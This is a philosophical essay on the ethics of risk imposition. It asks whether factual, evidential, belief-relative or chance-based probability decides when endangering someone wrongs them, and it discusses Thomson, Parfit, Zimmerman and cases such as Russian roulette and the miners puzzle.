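# Whose probability decides whether imposing a risk wrongs someone

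## What it means to ask whose probability counts

People impose risks on one another all the time, by driving, hosting barbecues or walking large dogs, and usually nobody gets hurt. Since the 1980s moral philosophers and legal theorists have argued over whether such an act can wrong the person it endangers even when no injury results. Many of their answers depend on the size of the risk, which depends in turn on the probability of injury. The same act can have several probabilities of injury, one drawn from the facts, another from statistics about similar acts, and others from what particular people knew or believed at the time.

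A simple case shows how the probabilities can differ. A revolver has six chambers and holds one live round. The shooter spins the cylinder, which comes to rest and will not move again before the hammer falls. The shooter does not check where the round has stopped. A bystander sees that it is not in line with the barrel but has no time to speak. The shooter points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber, and the sleeper does not wake and never finds out.

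How likely was the gun to fire?

| Where the probability comes from | Probability that the gun fires |
|---|---|
| All the facts, including where the round lies | 0 (with the round in line, and no misfire, it would be 1) |
| The shooter's evidence: one round, six chambers, a fair spin | 1/6 |
| The frequency with which the round stops in line over many spins | about 1/6 |
| The bystander's evidence, after a look at the cylinder | about 0 |
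| The sleeper's own estimate | none |

The shooter's probability and the bystander's are each correct given the information that person had, so the two could share what they knew afterwards and find nothing to dispute.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses, including an unwanted event, the probability of that event, and the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. The table uses the probability alone. In ordinary speech, whether there is a risk often depends on the facts instead. In the entry's example, someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. By that usage, the sleeper was never at risk. Yet most people would also call what the shooter did extremely risky, even after opening the cylinder.

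### What the numbers measure

A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. On his definition, the shooter has a credence of 1/6 that the gun will fire if they consider one coin a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays six coins if it fires and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that orthodox Bayesians require only that a person's credences obey the axioms of probability and change by a fixed rule when new evidence comes in. A shooter who foolishly puts the probability at one in a thousand because they feel lucky can satisfy both requirements. The table has no separate row for credence only because the example assumes that the shooter believes what the evidence supports.

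Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone happens to believe. Timothy Williamson, who identifies a person's evidence with what that person knows, points out that present evidence may tell strongly against a hypothesis of which everybody is irrationally certain. In symbols it is P(h | e), the probability of hypothesis h given evidence e, and the figure changes when e does. The shooter's evidence leaves the six chambers on a par, hence 1/6. The bystander has the same evidence plus a glimpse of the cylinder. Suppose such glimpses are right 99 times in 100, whether or not the round is in line. Then the probability that the round is in line, given that it looked clear, is

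(1/6 × 0.01) ÷ (1/6 × 0.01 + 5/6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500. That is why the table has "about 0" for the bystander and a flat 0 for the facts. Some philosophers doubt that evidence fixes probabilities of this kind at all. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, offers a workable substitute: the coherent credence that a conscientious reasoner with a good grasp of statistics would adopt on the evidence in question. On either version the phrase "the evidence" is incomplete until one adds whose evidence it is.

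Relative frequency is the share of cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurs. In Burri's example, if the people of a country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 serious accidents result, the frequency is one per million hours, even if nobody ever collected the figures. Similarly, if the weight of the round made the gun's loaded chamber tend to settle at the bottom, the frequency would fall below 1/6, even though the shooter's evidence could still support 1/6. However, frequencies are hard to apply to single events. Taken alone, this one pull of the trigger has a frequency of 0, just as a coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. An intermediate figure requires a group of similar cases, called the reference class, and any one event belongs to many such groups with different frequencies.

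Chance is supposed to avoid that difficulty. It is a probability that belongs to the world itself and applies to the single case. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), held that a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year regardless of what anyone believes about it or whether other atoms like it exist. He also held that chances change over time, and gave the example of a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start, drop to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and rise to 78% by 11:45. If the walker arrives at 11:49, it is 100% from then on.

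The chance of a shot from the revolver also changes over time. If spinning the cylinder is a chancy process, then before the spin the chance that the round would stop in line was 1/6. (Lewis thought coin-tossing was such a process, because air resistance depends partly on chance events among molecules; anyone who doubts this can substitute radioactive decay.) Once the cylinder has stopped, the round's position is a past fact, and on Lewis's principles the chance of whatever has already happened is 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains. The round stopped out of line, so the chance of a shot is 0 by the time the shooter pulls the trigger. The bystander can accept both figures. Lewis describes someone who hears in the afternoon, from a fairly reliable witness, that a coin tossed at noon fell heads. That person should be nearly sure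 that the coin fell heads, but remain as sure as before that the chance of heads just before the toss was 50%.

Writers who speak of "objective risk" may mean risk measured by frequency or risk measured by chance. The two measures differ for a stopped cylinder, where the frequency is still about 1/6 but the chance is 0. An appeal to the objective risk to the sleeper therefore settles nothing unless the writer says which measure they mean.

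Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, complicates chance further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace's picture of an intelligence that knows every force and position at one instant and can calculate the whole future from them. The entry warns against treating determinism as a claim about what anybody could predict, because a deterministic world may be unpredictable to any creature living in it, and parts of an indeterministic world may be easy to predict. If determinism is true, then while the cylinder was still turning, the strength of the shooter's flick and the friction in the mechanism had already fixed where the round would stop. Some criminal lawyers have concluded that determinism leaves no objective risk anywhere, while a number of philosophers reply that there can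 be objective chances even if determinism is true. Whoever is right, the round has a definite position once the cylinder has stopped, even if the spin was truly random.

### Pure risk, harm and wronging

The sleeper's case is one of pure risk, meaning that the injury never occurs and the person exposed to the danger is unaware of it. Rowe adopts both conditions in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021). The first ensures that what is objectionable about the act can't be traced to a wound. The second rules out fear. If the click woke the sleeper, the terror that followed would be a separate injury, and it would be hard to tell how much of the objection to the shooter's conduct came from the terror and how much from the risk.

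"Harm" has two common meanings in this literature. For the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, to harm people is to set back their interests, such as the interest in staying healthy or in being free from coercion. Other writers count people as harmed only if the act makes them worse off, usually compared with how they would have fared without it. Whether imposing a risk counts as harm can depend on which meaning is used, because people might have an interest in not being endangered, and a risk could set back that interest without otherwise affecting their lives.

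To wrong someone is to treat them in a way they have a moral claim against, whether or not it harms them. A burglar who enters an empty house, sits in the armchair for an hour and leaves everything as he found it wrongs the owner, though he may not harm her. Harm can also occur without a wrong, as when a shopkeeper opens a better bakery across the street from an old one and puts the old one out of business.

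### Parfit's three senses of "wrong"

The same act can look wrong from one of the standpoints in the table and blameless from another. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed in *On What Matters* that "wrong" has several corresponding senses. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* reproduces his definitions, which all rely on an "ordinary" sense that he leaves undefined. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

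Suppose that only the danger to the sleeper matters morally. The shooter then did nothing wrong in the fact-relative sense, because someone who knew all the facts would know that the trigger would produce only a click. The act was wrong in the belief-relative sense, because the shooter believed there was a one in six chance of killing someone. It was also wrong in the evidence-relative sense, if the evidence is the shooter's. The last two judgments would differ if the shooter had loaded the round, forgotten about it, and pulled the trigger sincerely believing the gun was empty, with the open box of ammunition still on the table. Pulling the trigger would then be wrong relative to the shooter's evidence but not relative to their beliefs.

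The definitions need care when applied to risk. Parfit writes of beliefs that might be true, but the original shooter never believed that the gun would fire. The relevant belief is about a probability, and what would make that belief true depends on which of the earlier notions of probability it concerns. It is also unclear what counts as "available". The bystander was a few feet away, and if the shooter could have learned what the bystander knew by asking a quick question, one could argue that this evidence was available to the shooter. Relative to that evidence, the act was close to harmless. The Philosophers' Magazine separates the evidence available, the evidence available to the agent, the agent's beliefs about what evidence is available, and what other people know even if the agent does not, each of which could support a different verdict on the shooter's act.

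The magazine's essay also questions whether "wrong" really has several senses. A tidier alternative keeps a single sense and asks whether an act is wrong *given only* the facts, the agent's beliefs, or somebody's evidence. The essay rejects this too, because no small set of facts makes an act wrong irrespective of everything else. Whether a woman ought to do what she promised depends on whether she promised freely, what else she has to do, and so on without end. Parfit's distinctions are useful however this dispute about the grammar of moral words is settled. Burri, for instance, uses just two of them, under the names "objective" permissibility (all the facts) and "subjective" permissibility (the agent's evidence when acting).

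### Four questions about one act

We can ask at least four questions about the shooter and the sleeper: whether it was permissible to pull the trigger, whether the shooter wronged the sleeper, whether the shooter harmed the sleeper, and whether the shooter is to blame. The probability relevant to one of these questions need not be the one relevant to the others.

Blame seems to depend most on the shooter's state of mind, since a person who had every reason to think the gun was a toy looks innocent even if it goes off. But the shooter's beliefs may not be enough to settle blame, because people blame each other for careless ignorance, and carelessness is a failure to believe what one's evidence supports. Harm seems to depend more on facts outside the shooter's mind. The sleeper woke up just as they would have otherwise, so anyone who thinks the sleeper was still harmed has to name an interest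 that a probability could set back, and say which probability.

Intuitions about permissibility divide. The encyclopedia's *Risk* entry describes a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50% risk of collapsing unless somebody reinforces it. Nobody reinforces it, and it holds. If the actual outcome determines permissibility, leaving the bridge alone was the right decision, which most people find hard to accept. A defender of that view can still call the decision reckless by using the facts to judge whether it was right and the engineers' evidence to judge whether they deserve blame.

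The remaining question, whether the shooter wronged the sleeper, depends on what the sleeper had a claim against. If the claim was against being shot, the shooter respected it, by luck. If it was against other people gambling with the sleeper's life, the shooter violated it on pulling the trigger, but we then have to specify whose probabilities make the act a gamble. Two philosophers who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about the act. One can hold that it was permissible and wronged nobody but was thoroughly blameworthy, and the other that it was impermissible and wronged the sleeper but did no harm.

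Rowe uses the common case of drunk driving. Beth drives home drunk, swerves along the road and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement. If she gets home without hitting anyone, then given all the facts, including how the journey went, the probability that she would injure Adam was 0. The frequency is the share of such journeys that end with an injured pedestrian, and it depends on whether one counts all drunken drives, only those on busy streets, or only those by people as drunk as Beth. Beth may have felt perfectly sure of her driving, while a sober passenger would have been frightened. Adam had no view, because he never noticed her.

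If Beth's own beliefs settle all four questions, her confidence counts in her favour, even though the drink may have produced it. If the facts settle them, Adam has nothing to complain of, and the reason for stopping the next drunk driver has to be something other than what Beth did to him. If evidence settles them, the passenger's evidence may be a better guide than Beth's. The answers also affect who owes compensation. In tort law, which compensates people for injuries, a claimant needs a foreseeable loss or harm, and Rowe points out that far more conduct would call for compensation if a risk were itself a harm. David McCarthy, whom Rowe cites as a dissenter, argues that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even when it harms no one. If so, Adam might have a claim against Beth without having lost anything.

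## Thomson's view that the facts decide (1983–1990)

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the facts more weight than most people would. In her essay "Imposing Risks" (1983), she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She claimed that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. Michael Zimmerman, in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), argues that these claims cannot both be true, and rejects the first.

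The two claims are in tension, because she caused the death by turning on the stove. Thomson was tentative at this stage. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), David McCarthy reads the essay as suggesting that it is hard to see what is wrong with letting an act's actual consequences determine whether it was permissible, but not as endorsing that idea.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) goes further than in her earlier work. She adopts a principle about means: if you have a claim that I not do something, and I would do it by doing a second thing, then you also have a claim that I not do the second thing. So if Thomson would kill her neighbour by turning on her stove, and he has a claim that she not kill him, he also has a claim that she leave the stove off.

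The book replaces the stove with a case Thomson calls "day's end". A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening the switch closes a circuit and, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, sets off a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns the neighbour. Thomson concludes that the man ought not to have flipped the switch. She holds that each person has a claim against others not to be harmed (her examples are setbacks to a person's interests such as burns, broken arms and death), and that the man infringed his neighbour's claim. He therefore wronged the neighbour, though he is not at all to blame.

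### Why he ought not to have flipped the switch

Thomson first separates what people ought to do from what they are at fault for. A man she calls Bloggs has a baby with a fever. After careful thought, he decides it would be best to starve the baby, does so, and the baby dies. A doctor might tell him that it was not his fault, but would add that he ought to have fed the baby. Parfit would say that starving the baby was not wrong in the belief-relative sense. Thomson thinks there is no sense of "ought" in which Bloggs was right to think he ought to starve the baby. Readers who disagree may write "objective" before every "ought" in her book.

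In her best-known argument about the light switch, Thomson supposes that we have found out about the circuit and see the man reaching for the switch. It would be very odd to tell him that he ought not to flip it if we share what we know, but that he may if we don't. It would be just as odd to say that the neighbour's rights depend on whether we speak up. Surely we would warn him because he already ought to leave the switch alone.

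The argument has some force, but the people giving the warning know about the circuit. When they say "you ought not to flip it", they may be judging by their own evidence, in which case the example doesn't show whether the facts or the speakers' evidence decides. In "day's end" as Thomson tells it, nobody knows about the circuit, so nobody can give the warning. In *Actions, beliefs, and consequences*, McCarthy (1998) accepts that the warning seems true but argues that duties could still depend on the agent's evidence.

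Thomson has another argument that does not rely on what an informed bystander would say. If the man had known about the circuit and flipped the switch anyway, he would have infringed a claim of his neighbour's. Thomson cannot see how the neighbour could have a claim that the man not burn him *through the man's own fault* without having the simpler claim that the man not burn him. People also infringe claims without fault in ordinary life. Suppose a manufacturer contracts to supply a hundred widgets to each of two companies but, through no fault of its own, can make only a hundred in time. At least one company will not get what it has a claim to. An opponent could still say that contracts are special, and that we can claim only reasonable care from strangers.

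The last piece of evidence is regret. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that people feel acute regret for bad outcomes they caused even when they know they were not at fault. The man in "day's end" will lie awake and shudder years later when he thinks of that evening. We would think less of him if he reacted like someone reading about the accident in a newspaper. An attractive explanation is that he shudders because he infringed a claim.

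Thomson does not draw that conclusion, because of a case in which she does nothing. A woman leaves a baby on Thomson's doorstep on a very cold night, hoping Thomson will find it, but Thomson has gone to bed early and finds the baby dead in the morning. She too will shudder for years, but she infringed no claim, since on her view nobody has a claim to be saved. She explains both cases by saying that each person recognises the truth of an "ought": the man ought not to have flipped the switch, and she ought to have taken the baby in. Bloggs, who in this story lives across the river, could also have saved the baby, but morality did not require him to, and he merely finds the news sad.

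The regret therefore supports her objective "ought" directly and her view of claims only indirectly. Even that support is weaker than it looks. Thomson thinks it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Someone who did so would presumably also shudder about it for years, despite having done nothing they ought not to have done.

### Probabilities as facts

Thomson thinks that probabilities matter as well as outcomes. Classical utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and G. E. Moore held that what a person ought to do depends only on what is and will be the case. Suppose that kicking one man will very probably save another man's life. Thomson kicks him, and the other man dies anyway. She thinks the kick was permissible, although she admits that she knows of no good argument either way. Likewise, a doctor may cut off an unconscious man's crushed leg if the man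 will probably live with the operation and will certainly die without it, even if he then dies.

In such cases, she says, the act gives someone an "advantage", equal to the increase in the probability of a good multiplied by how good it would be for that person. If the operation raises the patient's probability of survival from 0 to 0.8, and survival is worth 100 units to him, his advantage is 80 units, and he has received it whether or not he lives. An act that makes something bad for a person more probable puts that person at a "disadvantage".

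Thomson insists that these probabilities are not the agent's estimates. A gambler may mistakenly think a six is likely because none has come up lately. The gambler's estimates bear on whether the gambler is at fault, while the probabilities bear on what the gambler ought to do. But she does not say in these passages whether she means frequencies, chances or the support that some body of evidence provides.

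Thomson does say that probabilities are relative to a time. In her trolley example, five workmen will be on the main track when the trolley comes and one will be on a side track. Early in the morning, it is to every man's advantage that a passer-by will later turn the trolley. (If the six men drew lots for their places, this would cut each man's probability of dying from 5/6 to 1/6.) By three o'clock the men are in position, which has changed their probabilities of dying, and turning the trolley means certain death for the man on the side track.

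### Do we have a claim against risk?

If people have claims against harm, one might expect them to have claims against risks of harm too. Thomson calls this the Risk Thesis, which holds that anyone who exposes another person to a risk of harm infringes one of that person's claims. She tests it with a case in which a man clearing his land throws a log into the public highway without caring where it lands. A second man, who walks that way to work every morning, sees the log in time and does not trip. The first man seems to have acted wrongly, and the Risk Thesis would explain why.

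Thomson rejects a quick argument for the thesis, which says that we already have claims against harm and that a risk of death is perhaps itself a harm. The reason given for the second claim is that people would generally prefer a bruise to a small probability of death. Thomson rejects that claim. If she plays Russian roulette on someone who never finds out, and the gun does not fire, she sees no reason to say that she harmed him. A person can prefer a minor harm to a risk of a major one without the risk being a harm.

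Her other objections concern who would have the claims and how large the risks would be. Some people walk along the highway only occasionally, and one man is in Hong Kong that day but might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped. If every risk infringes a claim, the log-thrower infringed the claims of everyone who could have got there, and Thomson would rather her theory did not imply that.

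The obvious repair is the High-Risk Thesis, which says that we have claims only against high risks of harm. Thomson asks how high a risk must be to count as high. The answer depends partly on how bad the harm would be, since a one in ten probability of a bruise is much less serious than a one in ten probability of death. The harm is definite in the revolver case, but the walker in the log case might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck. No single harm is *the* harm that the log-thrower risked, so Thomson concludes that there is no such thing as the size of the risk he imposed.

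That conclusion is too quick. McCarthy, who defends the Risk Thesis, multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the log brings a 1% probability of a bruise (1 unit of harm), 0.1% of a broken arm (50 units) and 0.001% of death (10,000 units). The total is

(0.01 × 1) + (0.001 × 50) + (0.00001 × 10,000) = 0.16 units.

Finding a common scale for bruises and deaths is hard, but Thomson herself needs something like one to measure advantages. The method also gives the man in Hong Kong a claim so slight that almost any benefit would justify infringing it. McCarthy can accept this because, like Thomson, he thinks it is sometimes permissible to infringe a claim. But the method can't supply the probabilities. If the walker was always going to see the log, every figure in the sum should be 0 given all the facts.

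The High-Risk Thesis has problems that Thomson did not need to raise. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a player who puts one bullet in one of 100,000 empty revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. With six chambers, the probability of a shot is one in 600,000, which a threshold of one in 500,000 would not count as high. Yet it seems permissible to use force to stop the player. McCarthy imagines a man with a noxious chemical to dump. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a one in 100,000 risk of death, while dumping it in a river would expose a million people to a risk of one in a million each. If only the first risk is high, dumping it in the river infringes nobody's claim, although the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times greater.

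### How she condemns Russian roulette

Thomson accepts neither thesis, so she still has to explain why Russian roulette is wrong when the gun does not fire. She answers that it is wrong to impose a high risk of harm on someone unless the circumstances justify it. If an act's advantages can make it permissible, its disadvantages can make it impermissible. This explanation does not rely on any claim of the victim's, so the act can be wrong without wronging the person the player points the gun at.

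Many people will find this unsatisfying. Smith says the victim would see the act as a violation of his rights as well as something the player ought not to have done. McCarthy argues that the permission to use force in self-defence against the player must come from something more than the wrongness of the act, since being rude is often wrong but nobody may use force to prevent it. He thinks the permission comes from a right against risk.

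Thomson relies mainly on the law to explain why throwing the log was wrong. The risk to any one walker is too small to explain it, but throwing logs into the highway is illegal, partly because the danger would grow if everybody could do it. She says there would be nothing wrong with throwing a log onto a stretch of highway that the town had set aside for dumping debris, even if the same man chose to walk along it every day.

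### When the flash misses

Thomson then changes one detail of "day's end". The man flips the switch and the lightning flashes next door, but luckily the neighbour is not in its path. She says that if we think of the coincidences as part of the setting, already in place before he acted, we will think he imposed a high risk on his neighbour. Nothing justified the risk, so by her account of Russian roulette he acted wrongly. She expects readers to resist this, and attributes their resistance to a lingering feeling that nobody can act wrongly without being at fault. In a footnote she adds that this man will shudder too, at the thought that he nearly hurt someone.

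The resistance may also come from doubt that he imposed a high risk at all. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, compares the man at the switch with a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian. Neither is at fault. But driving is permissible only with certain precautions, whereas turning on a hall light requires none, and Burri counts only driving as foreseeably risky. So one can hesitate to call the man's act risky without believing that wrongdoing requires fault.

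The larger difficulty is how Thomson gets a *high* risk. The probability of a burn depends on what we hold fixed at nine o'clock:

| What we hold fixed when the man flips the switch | Probability that the flash burns the neighbour |
|---|---|
| Only what somebody could have known about the wiring | almost 0 |
| The actual wiring, but not where the neighbour is | high, if the neighbour is often in the flash's path |
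| The actual wiring and where the neighbour is | 0 |

To conclude that the man acted wrongly, Thomson needs the probability in the middle row, which counts the wiring but not the neighbour's position. But the neighbour's position is as much a fact as the wiring. If both count, the risk is zero and the man did nothing wrong. In the original version, counting both gives a probability of 1, which fits her verdict in that case.

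The order of events does not justify treating the two facts differently. Thomson counts the coincidences because they came before the act, but when the man touched the switch the neighbour was already safe, or so nearly safe that a fraction of a second could hardly matter. What people could have known does not justify it either, since nobody could have discovered the wiring in advance, whereas the neighbour knew which room he was in.

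In other cases, Thomson lets a person's position affect his probability of harm. The man in Hong Kong was very unlikely to trip over the log because of where he was, and at three o'clock turning the trolley is certain to kill one workman because of where he is standing. This conflicts with one possible reason for counting the wiring but not the neighbour's position, which is that the wiring makes the act dangerous while his position only determines whether the danger reaches him. That distinction is natural and fits how people talk about near misses, but if being on the side track can raise a man's probability of dying to 1, being in the far corner of a room should be able to lower it to 0.

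She could try measuring the probability at an earlier time. Suppose the last coincidence happened at ten to nine, when the neighbour was still wandering about the house. At that point, it may have been quite likely that flipping the switch at nine would burn him. In the trolley case, she lets the morning's probabilities decide what the passer-by may do in the afternoon. But in the switch case, flipping the switch at nine carried almost no risk as of the morning, before the coincidences, and she gives no rule for choosing ten to nine over the morning. Also, if the neighbour had settled in his safe corner before the last coincidence, there would be no moment when the wiring was in place and his position was still uncertain.

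Her treatment of Russian roulette depends on a similar choice. With *n* bullets in *m* chambers, she says, the player imposes an *n* in *m* chance of death, although no bullet was under the firing pin. She counts the bullets but ignores their positions. The player's own evidence would justify that figure, but a rule based only on the agent's evidence would also leave out the hidden wiring. A rule based on all the facts would include the wiring, but it would put the risk at 0 for both the revolver and the flash that missed. If the spin of the cylinder is a chancy process, the chance before the spin is *n* in *m*, but using that figure again requires a reason for measuring the chance at that time.

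The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that, at least for moral purposes, ordinary facts and scientific knowledge are not enough to settle what risk one person has imposed on another. We also have to make assumptions about what someone in that person's position ought to have known. On this approach, the man at the switch imposed no high risk, because nobody ought to have known about the wiring. The player who spins the cylinder and fires without looking still imposes a high risk. Most people would give the same verdicts, but Perry's approach makes the size of a risk depend on what people can be expected to know, and Thomson had tried to keep what we ought to do independent of that.

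## The case that evidence decides (1980–2014)

Thomson accepted that people ignorant of the facts will sometimes act wrongly without realising it. Her view has more trouble with cases in which sensible people choose an act they *know* is not the best on the facts. Donald Regan published such cases in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), and Parfit gave the best-known version in an unpublished 1988 paper.

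### The miners and the drugs

A flood threatens ten miners in a mine with two shafts, A and B. All ten are in the same shaft, but the rescuers have no idea which. They have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the one the miners are in, all ten survive. If they block the other, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and drowns them. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the water kills only the lowest miner.

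| | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Almost everyone agrees that the rescuers should block neither. Suppose they had a clue, and the probability on their evidence that the miners were in A was *p*. Blocking A would then save 10*p* miners on average, which exceeds the nine saved by blocking neither only if *p* is above 0.9.

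Yet the rescuers know that leaving both shafts open is not the best option, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save all ten. If people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, the rescuers can work out that they ought not to leave both open. Thomson's appeal to probabilities in the world does not obviously help, because the miners are already in one shaft or the other.

Ordinary uncertainty causes less trouble for the fact-relative view, as a review of Zimmerman's 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Suppose a doctor withholds penicillin from a patient with a minor illness because, for all the doctor knows, it could be poison. The penicillin would in fact have cured the patient, so on the fact-relative view the doctor acted wrongly. But a doctor who held that view would have thought "I don't know what I ought to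 do", not "I am about to do wrong".

Frank Jackson's drugs case (1991) puts a doctor in the rescuers' position. Jill's patient John has a skin complaint. Drug B would partly cure it. Of drugs A and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and Jill's evidence does not favour either. Holly Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, sets out the case with Zimmerman's figures: a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0 and death −100. The expected value of giving drug A is

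(0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25,

and drug C has the same expected value. Drug B is worth 40 for certain. Jill would have to be more than 93% sure that A was the cure before it became the better bet.

Zimmerman used the case to argue that the fact-relative view is false. He argued that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, all things considered. A conscientious doctor in Jill's place would give drug B. But if she accepted the fact-relative view, she would believe that giving drug B was wrong, since she knows that one of the other drugs is better.

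The argument is meant to overcome an older defence by G. E. Moore. If a driver speeds out of a side road and happens to meet no traffic, Moore would call the driver blameworthy but deny that the driver did anything wrong. That may be an adequate judgment after the event, but as Jill picks up drug B, she can conclude from it only that she is about to do something wrong for which nobody will blame her.

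Judgements made in hindsight seem to support Zimmerman too. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, imagines that the rescuers gamble on shaft A and the miners turn out to be there. Andrić thinks the rescuers should still conclude that they acted wrongly, because they took an irresponsible risk. But he contrasts them with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying, on good evidence, to avoid doing either. When Oedipus learns the truth, he judges that he acted wrongly, which supports the view that the facts decide. Andrić leaves the tension unresolved. One difference is that the rescuers knew their evidence was incomplete, whereas Oedipus did not know his was misleading.

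### How defenders of the facts reply

Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, thinks blameless wrongdoing is very common. If he walks out of a cloakroom with your jacket because it looks just like his, he violates your right to your property, though nobody should resent him for it. This account applies to Oedipus, but not to Jill, who knows what she is doing.

In his chapter *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, Graham argues that a conscientious person in Jill's position can knowingly do wrong, because she cares about how wrong her options are. Killing John would be a much graver wrong than curing him only partly, so Jill will accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one.

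Suppose we measure the gravity of a wrong by how far the result falls short of the best Jill could have achieved. Drug A is then equally likely to fall short by 0 or by 150, an average of 75, while drug B is certain to fall short by 10. The option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the greatest expected value, because the expected value of the best available result (here 50) is the same whichever option she takes. On this measure, Graham's conscientious doctor and Zimmerman's will always make the same choice.

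Graham still has to explain why it sounds right to say that Jill *ought* to give drug B. He suggests that this "ought" concerns means to an end, as when the devil thinks he ought to cause a plague rather than an earthquake because the plague will bring more suffering. Smith objects that Jill ought to give drug B even if she doesn't care about morality. Graham's later version refers instead to the goals that Jill ideally should have. Smith replies that these would have to be moral goals, which makes the "ought" a moral one. This seems right, and it leaves Graham with two moral standards, although he wanted only one.

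Graham has a better reply to the complaint that a fact-relative theory is useless to people who lack the facts. A selfish person might become convinced of hedonism, the view that a person's well-being depends only on pleasures and pains. That person can estimate how much pleasure and pain each option may bring, weigh the possibilities by their probabilities, and choose. Nobody concludes from this that well-being depends on the person's evidence. Graham sees no reason why a moral theory could not guide people the same way.

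On the facts, the rescuers ought to block A or to block B, and it seems to follow that they ought to block a shaft. Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer point out that the rescuers could know this and still be foolish to act on it. A blog post, *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), rejects the inference because one way of blocking a shaft is to block the wrong one and drown everybody. Without the inference, the fact-relative view no longer implies that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, but it still implies that blocking neither is wrong.

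The dispute matters more when someone takes a risk and it turns out well. It may look verbal if both sides would give drug B, but suppose Jill gives John drug A on a whim and it cures him. Zimmerman thinks she wronged him. On the fact-relative view, she gave him the best treatment there was, and it is hard to see what claim of his she could have infringed.

### Rights that follow the evidence

Zimmerman once leaned towards Moore and Thomson, but Regan's examples changed his mind. He now holds that an agent ought to do whatever offers the best prospect, given the values at stake and the agent's own evidence. He calls this the Prospective View. In simple cases, the best prospect is the option with the greatest expected value.

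Zimmerman's *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007) develops the view through an example from W. D. Ross, in which a borrower has promised to return a book by Friday. In 1930 Ross held that only success counts, so a borrower who packs the book carelessly has done his duty if it arrives. By 1939 he held that the borrower's duty depends on his own opinion of what he ought to do. Zimmerman rejects both positions. If believing an act to be right made it right, the vilest act would be right for anyone who sincerely approved of it, and there would be no point in investigating one's duties.

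Suppose the borrower can choose between two delivery services. All his evidence favours the first, which will in fact lose the book. Zimmerman thinks the borrower ought to use the first. Zimmerman also accepts that a person has a right that someone else do something only if that other person has an obligation to her to do it. So the lender has no right that the book arrive, only a right that the borrower do what gives the best prospect of its arriving. Zimmerman says this makes her right "hostage" to the borrower's abilities and evidence. If the borrower chooses the service with the worse prospect and the book arrives anyway, he has infringed her right although she has lost nothing.

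Zimmerman makes the same point about a doctor driving to a patient. The doctor can take one of three roads. One takes 30 minutes. Another takes 25 minutes and the third takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor doesn't know which of these two is which. The doctor tosses a coin to choose between them and happens to get the quick one, so the patient gets help sooner than if the doctor had responsibly taken the 30-minute road. Zimmerman thinks the patient could still reasonably be furious on learning of the gamble, because the doctor wronged him. The patient was wronged without being harmed, and the wrong depends entirely on what the doctor knew when choosing a road.

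The same reasoning supports Zimmerman's rejection of Thomson's claim, in the stove case, that she ought not to have caused her neighbour's death. Her principle about means implies that someone with a claim against being killed also has a claim against the act that kills. Zimmerman can reason in the other direction that, because the neighbour had no claim that she leave the stove off, he had no claim against being killed in that way.

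Littlejohn's *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice of Zimmerman's 2008 book of the same name, describes how Mustard cooks dinner for his new neighbour, Plum. He has good evidence that his mushrooms are safe, but they are poisonous, and Plum falls violently ill. Another neighbour, White, is equally ill from food that had nothing to do with Mustard. Mustard has enough medicine for only one of them. Littlejohn thinks Mustard has a stronger duty to help Plum, and that this is hard to explain if Mustard never infringed any of her rights.

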